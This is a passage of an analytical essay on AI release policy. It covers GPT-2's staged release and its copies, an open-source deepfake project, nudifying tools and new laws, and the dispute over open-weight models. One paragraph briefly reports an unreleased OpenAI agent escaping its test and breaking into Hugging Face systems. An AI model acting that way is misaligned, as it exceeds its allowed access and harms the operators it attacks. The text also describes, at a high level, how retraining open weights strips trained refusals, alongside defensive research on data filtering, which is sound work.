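By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. It announced on 20 August that coordination was "difficult, but possible", since nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University published one. The table shows what the main groups did with their models.

| Group | What it published in 2019 | What it kept back |
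|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a language-AI company | Smaller models | The largest size, until OpenAI released its own |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover's code and smaller versions in May, the largest in September | The largest version for about four months, except from researchers who asked |
| AI21, an Israeli company | A 345-million-parameter model | Larger versions |
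| NVIDIA, a chip maker | Code for training a model of 8.3 billion parameters | The weights |
| Two students at Brown | A full-size copy, in August | Nothing |
| Salesforce, a software company | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, in September | Nothing |

The companies that held back did not necessarily share OpenAI's fears. AI21 thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news, but waited out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that publishing before OpenAI would have been unfair, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from OpenAI's work. Cameron thought NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, but as an OpenAI employee, Cameron was not a neutral judge of the effect of OpenAI's warnings. Companies could also use internal review to enforce decisions to withhold models, which university departments rarely do.

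Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, and decided to build their own model when OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of one of the smaller versions. Zellers gave Grover's largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no way to respond when attackers built better ones. His team had found that a version of Grover was good at recognising articles that Grover had written.

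Detection is a weaker defense than this suggests. In November OpenAI reported a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flags would be false.

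*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that the Brown students adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. They wanted to show that many people could replicate GPT-2, since two master's students with no experience of language models had managed it. They also argued that researchers needed such models to detect fake text. They had written to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no answer, whereas Leahy, who had announced his plans publicly, got a call from OpenAI within a day. Nobody at OpenAI spoke with the students, though a conversation might not have changed their minds.

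Salesforce went further, because CTRL let users choose the style and subject of the text, including posts in the style of a conspiracy theorists' online forum. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL was easier to steer. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence, hate or human rights abuses, but acknowledged that the request had "no legal force". It also said that experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, had reviewed the release. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions and made no recommendation. Salesforce told him that its answers were confidential.

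### Why the chip makers helped

Leahy, Zellers's team, the Brown students and Salesforce all used Google's chips, which the students got from Google for free. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, so people who later build on it tend to rent or buy the same kind. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's TPUs, since for a while it was much easier to train such models on them than on anything else. NVIDIA responded by publishing training code for its own chips. It kept its model weights private, but Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could now make a model like GPT-2.

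According to Gokaslan, the Google team that lent the chips asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's project had drawn too much attention. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it wasted on nine more attempts after their best one. They estimated that a single run cost about $50,000, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

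OpenAI had asked researchers for restraint, while companies that sold computing had a commercial reason to help them copy GPT-2. Security researchers who agreed to embargoes did not face quite the same situation, since software companies usually wanted the vulnerabilities kept secret.

### Four to seven months

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Several groups cooperated though they had no obligation to, but so many people could make a copy that OpenAI could not persuade them all.

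He also thinks OpenAI weakened its own plan by giving other researchers so little access. OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners. Zellers's team and the Brown students both first wanted to study GPT-2, and built copies when they could not. Giving more researchers access would have created some risk of leaks, but it would have removed one of the best reasons for copying the model.

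It is less clear that the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat. By then, other full-size models had been public for at least two months. One of OpenAI's partners, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that people could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took that small difference as a reason to release the full model.

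Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of predicting when those risks will arrive and how severe they will be. He still thought governments should monitor such systems, but had become more wary of giving them powers based on imagined future risks. His criticism of forecasters is fair when applied to the warnings about GPT-2, but it counts for less against Shlegeris's argument, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous.

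In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an API, rather than repeat the GPT-2 experiment. Training GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much computing as training GPT-2, so far fewer people could copy it. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which, according to VentureBeat, set out to publish the code and weights for a similar model.

High training costs also give only temporary protection. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, a hobbyist could match its score on a standard set of tests for less than $100, in two or three hours on eight rented chips. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If it keeps falling at that rate, a model that costs a hundred times what GPT-2 did will cost about $43,000 to train within about five years, and an undergraduate with a generous sponsor will be able to copy it.

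## Open-source deepfake tools

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has put one person's likeness onto another's body. In 2019 the company Deeptrace estimated that 96% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography, almost all of it depicting women. Leahy could only guess at the harm his copy of GPT-2 might do when he decided what to do with it, but people who write open-source deepfake tools know that deepfakes have victims. Anyone can already download the code for these tools.

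### Eleven contributors

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people from an open-source deepfake project. The project began with a face-swapping program that an anonymous user posted in a forum that Reddit later banned. The project's first leader copied the program to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. The project's chat server and forum often had more than 500 users online at once.

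Widder asked the leaders for permission and wrote an invitation with them, which one leader posted in the chat server. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two took place by text chat. The volunteers included developers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes for a living. All eleven were men, so the study has the gap that Ensmenger saw in Coleman's book and leaves out women, whom deepfakes mostly hurt.

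The researchers picked this project because, unlike its rivals, it had taken a public stand on ethics. The interviews therefore show how people reason when they are trying to behave fairly well. They probably reveal little about a rival project whose GitHub page, according to the leaders, linked directly to a pornography site.

### Why they thought they had no control

Contributors most often blamed the licence. One leader treated freedom zero as a fact about the world, saying that free software comes with no restrictions on use, "And we can't do anything about that." Another contributor pointed out that code under the GPL stays under the GPL. A moderator thought that closing the code would "kill the project" because volunteers would stop helping.

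The project's leaders discussed adding a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to label videos as fake, but decided against both because anyone could delete them from the code. One leader also feared that users would move to a copy of the project without the filter or the forum's rules.

Many contributors believed the technology would spread whatever they did, as people had said about GPT-2. One leader thought somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, and added that this person would otherwise have used a competing tool. Others compared the project to paint or Photoshop, much as Stallman compares a program to a pen.

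Some went further and argued, much as Zhang had about GPT-2, that spreading harmless deepfakes protects people by teaching them to check a video before trusting it. That is reasonable for fake news, which works only if people believe it. But a pornographic fake can humiliate the woman in it even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the argument doesn't apply to most of the deepfakes Deeptrace counted.

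Several contributors were reassured by how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake, because they thought few malicious people would make the effort. One guessed that the leaders kept the tool difficult on purpose. But a leader told Widder that he wanted to make it as accessible as possible. The leaders were also working to make the results more realistic, so the project was removing any protection the difficulty might have provided.

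### The limits they set

The project's leaders still restrained its users. They published a statement that the software was for ethical uses, not for swapping faces without consent. They banned sexual material from the forum and chat server, where even discussing it meant immediate expulsion. They also refused technical help to anyone who seemed to be making pornography. One leader didn't object to pornography itself, but he refused all such requests because he couldn't tell whether they involved a consenting wife or a neighbour's child.

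Some of this came from conscience. Contributors talked about consent, and one asked himself whether he would show a video to his mother. But some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent as long as nobody else saw it. That is one reading of the condition that "no one else is hurt", but the person depicted might well disagree with it.

The project also faced pressure from companies it needed in order to reach users. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord, which hosted its chat server, had banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also adopted a code of conduct, which no law required but GitHub demanded before it would remove the login page. The leaders resented that the rival with the pornography link had apparently faced no such trouble.

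The table separates what the project could control from what it could not.

| Matter | Could the project control it? | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Its forum and chat server | Yes | Banned sexual material |
| Its technical support | Yes | Refused to help with pornography |
| Filters and watermarks in its own version | Yes | Left them out |
| Ease of use and realism | Largely | Tried to improve both |
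| The licence | Only when it first chose one | Chose the GPL |
| Copies that people already had | No | Nothing |
| Versions that other people made | No | Nothing |

The claim of powerlessness is true of the last two rows. By the time of the interviews, it was also nearly true of the licence, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. But Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who complained that the licence left him no control had helped to choose it.

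The GPL allows developers to include a filter, though users can remove it. Even Stallman allows developers to leave out features they disapprove of. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview, Widder calls a removable filter a "speed bump", because many people who want to make pornography can't program and wouldn't know how to remove it. One of the contributors had made the same point. Nobody tested this on the project's users, so we don't know how many a filter would have stopped, or for how long. One person could have published an unfiltered copy for everyone else.

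The leader feared losing his influence over users who left for such a copy. This is the best argument against a filter, but it is weaker than it looks, because the forum's rules had little influence over people who made pornography with the software anyway. Another leader admitted that these people would not tell the project what they were doing.

The project also could have done more with the information it had. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that users were making pornography. He could not have taken the program away from them, but he did not ban them either, and he used their reports to improve the software for them. He accepted that someone could argue he should ban them.

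### How much harm easier tools have done

The difficulty of making deepfakes no longer protects many people from being targeted. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people with no technical skill make fake nudes within minutes.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most are small add-on files that let an existing model, such as Stable Diffusion, reproduce a person's likeness. Someone with a good home computer can make one in fifteen minutes from as few as twenty pictures. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted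 women.

People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022. The researchers judged each model by its name, tags and description and did not run any of them, so the figure doesn't measure the number of victims or sexual images. But many of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose, which the sites forbid. Hawkins and colleagues also cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Earlier research cited by Widder's team found that victims suffered anxiety, became ill and lost jobs. Kevin Butler, who studies the forums where people exchange these tools, sees a strong link with domestic violence, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026).

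The clearest evidence that ease of use matters comes from Hugging Face, now the main site for sharing open models. Its "Spaces" are web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, asked nine leading image-editing models on the site to show a clothed woman topless (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The woman was AI-generated, and the request was one plain sentence with no tricks. Seven of the nine models complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) states that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

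AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Some targeted children. These tools probably attract people whom other services turn away, so the figures don't describe users of image editors in general. But they suggest that an easy-to-use open tool with no filter will attract a great deal of abuse.

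### New laws and old forums

Governments have started to restrict both the images and the tools. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The European Union banned the tools from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which requires a person's explicit consent both to the making of an intimate image and to what it shows. The law therefore treats making an image without consent as harmful, whether or not anyone shares it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

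The European ban also bears on the deepfake project's choice about filters. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers both systems designed to make these images and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. A developer who leaves out a filter because somebody might delete it now takes a legal risk. The ban's effect on volunteers who give their code away is less clear, since much of the AI Act applies to commercial supply.

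EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and still let companies export the banned systems. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still available in the EU just after the ban took effect, though it was too soon then to judge the law.

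There is much better evidence that users moved elsewhere than that they changed their minds. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. That December, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face was hosting dozens of models for making pornography of female celebrities, against its own policy. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* found that as sharing the images became legally riskier, some users of the message board 4chan were learning to make their own in private.

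*It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) covers 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, users shared 156 add-on files that targeted 141 female celebrities. Reddit's users tended to be less skilled and posted links to 54 commercial nudifying services. Experienced users on these forums taught newcomers, giving them the help that the deepfake project refused to give. The project's refusal still kept its own members from doing this work, but determined beginners could learn elsewhere.

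Hugging Face has also come under pressure. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the company to the European Commission and two French authorities in July 2026. The day after the referral, the US Congress sent Hugging Face's chief executive a letter about AI Forensics' findings (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Of the nearly 500 Spaces the researchers reviewed, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. GitHub's demands had changed how the deepfake project behaved because GitHub enforced them. Hugging Face also had a rule against these images, but left enforcement almost entirely to each Space's developers.

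### Do AI models keep their communities?

Leaders can refuse help or expel people only if they stay with a project and its users need them. Debian and the Linux kernel have had such leaders for decades. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for similar leaders on Hugging Face, using records of 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024.

Only 8.5% of the models studied had any comments or proposed changes. Activity around a model lasted about six weeks on average and involved about two people. Larger groups faded faster, whereas popular software projects usually last longer than obscure ones. Users gathered around a new release and then left for the next. The researchers saw this pattern among people interested in image generation and among users of models labelled as unsuitable for some audiences.

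Part of the reason is technical, because outsiders can do little to repair a trained model, whereas they can improve an ordinary program line by line. They mostly correct the model's documentation or ask for help running it. When a better model appears, they have little reason to stay with the old one, so threatening to exclude them from it does not deter them.

There are exceptions, such as Geneformer, a model for studying genes, whose maintainer answers questions and accepts substantial changes to the code. But a community can last without restraining its members. The forums that Butler studied have lasted. OrangeMix, which draws anime characters, also kept its users for a long time, and its developer simply tells them that they are responsible for any sexual images they make.

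Choksi and colleagues counted only activity on Hugging Face, but some groups that last longer than any one model meet elsewhere. EleutherAI, which Leahy co-founded, talks mostly on Discord. The deepfake project also kept its rules in a forum and a chat server, so a community could carry such rules from one model to the next if its leaders wanted them.

For most models, the only party still involved after release is the company that hosts the files. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII), so Hugging Face could plausibly do the same. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that a test can't look only for nudity, because some people consent to sexual images. It also has to check whether the person in the original picture is still recognisable in the result. Such a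 test can identify a tool that can undress a real person, but it can't show whether a particular person agreed to it. The deepfake project's leader couldn't tell that either when he decided to refuse everyone.

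## Open-weight models and the fight over restricting them

Hugging Face can remove an undressing tool from its own site, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of every open-weight model and of ordinary code, as the US government found when PGP spread abroad. So hackers can fairly ask why anyone should treat weights differently.

Misuse of an open-weight model is harder to fix with a patch than a flaw in ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its maintainers publish a patch, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out that patching fails when the danger comes from the users. A developer can publish a safer version of a model, but anyone who wants the dangerous version has reason to keep it.

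The other difference is in safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests. A company that keeps the model on its own machines can also filter what people type, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, only the trained refusals remain, and users can retrain the weights to remove them. Seger and colleagues wrote that no reliable way existed to prevent this. Users can also train in abilities the developer never tested, so a safety test before release is less informative about an open model than about a closed one.

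In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and export controls then forced the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No order could have taken a model with public weights offline. A safety official may see this control as a good reason to keep weights private, while a hacker is more likely to notice that customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they relied on, and to want a copy that nobody can switch off.

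### Why EleutherAI published its models

EleutherAI has been on both sides of the argument over restricting open-weight models. Connor Leahy and two others started the group on a chat server in July 2020, a year after Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2. Its volunteers wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

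Leahy defended the plan on the group's blog in June 2021. His argument went roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 already existed, and OpenAI had explained enough about it for any well-funded group to build its own.
2. A government or large company that wanted to misuse such a model therefore didn't need EleutherAI's help.
3. Academics and independent researchers did need help, because they could not afford to train a large model and OpenAI would not let them look inside GPT-3.
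4. Some of those researchers were trying to find out how to make such models safe, so publishing would do more good than harm.

In 2019 Buck Shlegeris persuaded Leahy that laboratories needed time to check their models before others pressured them into a release. By June 2021 OpenAI had been offering access to GPT-3 for a year, so Leahy had not simply changed his mind.

The second step is the weakest because it applies only to attackers with plenty of money. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained GPT-J on posts from 4chan's political board and used it to post thousands of offensive messages there. Hugging Face blocked further downloads of his version. A year later the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails, whose seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J. Neither Kilcher nor a small-time fraudster would have trained a six-billion-parameter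 model from scratch. It is unclear how much harm these models did, since fraudsters could already write convincing emails.

Leahy's argument also applied only to copies of what already existed, so it doesn't support publishing a model more capable than any in private hands. The group held back very little. It left an archive of erotic stories out of the Pile, its public collection of training text, and also excluded the historical record of the US Congress because of two centuries of racist speeches. It never released a model as large as the full-size GPT-3, but a shortage of computing power explains that better than restraint does.

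The safety research that Leahy promised did follow. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how much of their training text language models memorise, which matters because that text can include private information. They found that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training text, the Pile. They could check this only because EleutherAI had published both the weights and the text. Another team used GPT-J to find where a model stores a fact, such as the location of a landmark, and to edit that fact. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order and saved at 154 points during training, so researchers could see when an ability or a fault first appeared. Customers of a closed model, who see little more than its answers, could not have done most of this work.

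In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a safety company, and he has since campaigned for strict limits on the most powerful AI. EleutherAI kept publishing models, but some of its members began looking for safeguards that would still work after a model was published.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that has learned something dangerous and then learned to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether it is better for the model never to learn it. The team worked as follows:

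1. A simple program searched the training text for terms connected with dangerous biology.
2. A small trained classifier examined the documents that this search had picked out, and the team discarded those it judged dangerous.
3. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison.
4. It tested them with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and with questions on unrelated subjects.
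5. It then played the attacker, retraining the filtered models on text about biological threats to see how quickly they could catch up.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training have mostly failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as existing methods and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

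These results are encouraging, but they have limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects less against people who already have the right documents. The models were small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of what the team removed. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to what a person could do in a laboratory. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because learning to program well teaches a model much of what it needs to find flaws in programs.

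Hackers should find this safeguard easier to accept than most others. It doesn't require vetting users or adding licence restrictions, so it is compatible with freedom zero. It does make the model somewhat less useful to virologists, who, like attackers, could restore the lost capability only by retraining the model on a great deal of specialist text.

### The case for withholding some models

In 2023, when models were much weaker, Seger and colleagues made one of the fullest arguments for restriction. They accepted that open source had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and thought that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they expected that some models would soon help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thought that publishing those could do more harm than good.

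Their argument depends on who gains more from openness. They agreed that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable. Attackers could disable the safeguards and would learn more about how to exploit the model. For defenders, the model's faults would be slow and expensive to study and often have no simple fix. Any fix might never reach the many products others had built on the model.

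Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess what people could retrain a model to do, as well as what it does on release. If the danger was too great, developers should withhold the weights "at least initially" and give researchers and auditors controlled access. They also recommended that governments enforce this where the stakes were high enough, through measures such as licensing or fines. They suggested that such models might become safe to publish once society had better defenses. That gives a reason to end the restriction eventually but doesn't set a date, and security researchers accepted embargoes partly because they knew when the embargoes would end.

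### What does one more open model add?

The best-known reply is that a model's danger matters less than what it adds to the danger that already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set this out in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone who wants to restrict open models, they argued, should name a specific threat and describe how serious it already is without them and what defenses exist. The critic should then show how much worse open models make it. In short:

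added risk = risk if the model is published − risk if it is not

A model adds almost no risk when it explains something already in every university library, however alarming the answer looks. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research then available did not establish the added risk for most kinds of misuse. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, was a co-author, and Seger and colleagues had also thanked her for comments on their paper, so at least some people were listening to both sides. That July, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency also found too little evidence to justify restrictions, SAN's *White House says no need to restrict “open-source” artificial intelligence* reported.

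The test is reasonable, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a developer compares each new open model only with the previous one, and each raises the risk by 5%. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. Using a closed model as the baseline has a different problem, because the company can still withdraw that model or block a dangerous user.

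OpenAI made both comparisons in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This was a far better test than asking the model dangerous questions, because it measured what an attacker could do with the weights. The retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" level of risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI took these findings as support for publishing.

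Biology remains the most worrying case, and the evidence on it is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections around a new closed model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. But in a trial that summer, the research group Active Site gave novices laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners competent at this work, but much less is known about how much later models would help beginners or people with training.

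In cybersecurity, open models have helped both attackers and defenders. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, describes how an unreleased OpenAI agent escaped its test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it defended itself partly with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu. Its whole business is open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. But its account fits the experience of Anil Madhavapeddy, who could examine his own library for flaws only after he switched from Claude to an open Chinese model.

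The clearest evidence that open weights add harm concerns sexual images. AI Forensics found that most leading open image editors will undress a woman on request, while the main closed products refuse. People also need public weights to make the add-ons that reproduce a real person's likeness. Most arguments about open models focus on pandemics and cyberwar, which may well be worse, but sexual images are already harming women and girls.

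### How far behind are open models?

If open models are years behind closed ones, withholding a dangerous closed model gives society time to prepare. In the summer of 2026, the best comparison between open and closed models was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with the weights to follow on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a general ranking of models' text answers, and cost roughly 40% less.

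On cybersecurity tests, however, The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading Western models "by a wide margin". Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, and 2026 estimates from Filippo Valsorda and Reuters' sources are close to that, but the gap may be longer in areas like cybersecurity. The closed companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and they have released new ones since July.

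Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks distillation partly explains how Chinese companies keep up with American ones. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which takes far less computing than starting from scratch. Amodei writes in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead. If he is right, withholding weights protects American companies for less time because competitors can train on the answers their services provide.

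### The ban that Washington considered

American officials had tried to restrict Chinese open models before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a proposal to let companies host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules under its powers to protect supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these efforts. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

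By July some of the officials who had blocked the earlier proposals had left, and K3 had alarmed those who wanted a ban. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights and run them in private. Export rules on encryption ran into the same problem in the 1990s. A ban would probably still work on large American companies, whose lawyers would insist on obeying it. Amodei objected mainly on this ground, arguing that people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mainly protect companies like his from competition.

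The administration treated the openness of these models and how Chinese companies had made them as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's work. In early August, the administration planned a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan excluded open models.

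This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The White House may have recognized this problem. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported eight days later that it was preparing to include powerful open models in the tests. But a voluntary American scheme would not have covered Moonshot in any case. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for K3.

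In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open-source AI of its own to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor blacklisted their makers over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

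### The industry letter and who signed it

While officials were still debating a ban, technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. In the text, which appears in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They nevertheless argue against prohibition, for these reasons:

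- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- Closed models can also fail, or attackers can break into them, in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.
- A wide community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had signed because the list of signatories kept growing. On 24 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. The next day, Xinhua named OpenAI among the signatories in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Both reports were correct when written. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls OpenAI a later signer, and the current list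 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes it.

| Date in 2026 | Where the count comes from | Signatories | OpenAI among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Nvidia's copy of the letter | 25 | No |
| 25 July | Xinhua | 32 | Yes |
| 2 August | Willison | 235 | Yes |
| 3 August | Microsoft's page | More than 270 | Yes |

OpenAI was therefore not an original signatory but joined within about a day. Google joined that weekend, and Anthropic never did. People also confuse this letter with one from the same month in which 179 start-ups opposed a ban on foreign models. They argued that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence", as TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports.

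OpenAI's signature is somewhat surprising. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. According to The Decoder's summary, the New York Times says that both pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness", and that the country needed a national framework for evaluating models quickly. OpenAI had not explained how such a framework would treat open weights. The company could sign without giving up much, because the letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but does not rule out testing.

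Amodei denies that Anthropic ever asked for a ban on open models, and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He disputes the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of a pandemic virus, which an attacker might make quickly with AI's help, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

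This is a good objection to the letter's comparison with software security, where a patch can reach users within days. The objection is weaker for cybersecurity itself, and Amodei says tests should settle the question case by case. Whatever its motives, Anthropic would gain commercially if testing slowed its competitors. The rule would be fairer if an independent body ran the tests and if they were quick enough for a volunteer group to complete. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree.

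Among open-source bodies, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation signed at the start, and EleutherAI joined later. Neither the Open Source Initiative nor the Free Software Foundation was on the 3 August list. EleutherAI's signature is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, which found a way to make an open model safer. Finding such methods is much of what the signatories predict a wide community will do.

### Volunteers' openness and companies' interest

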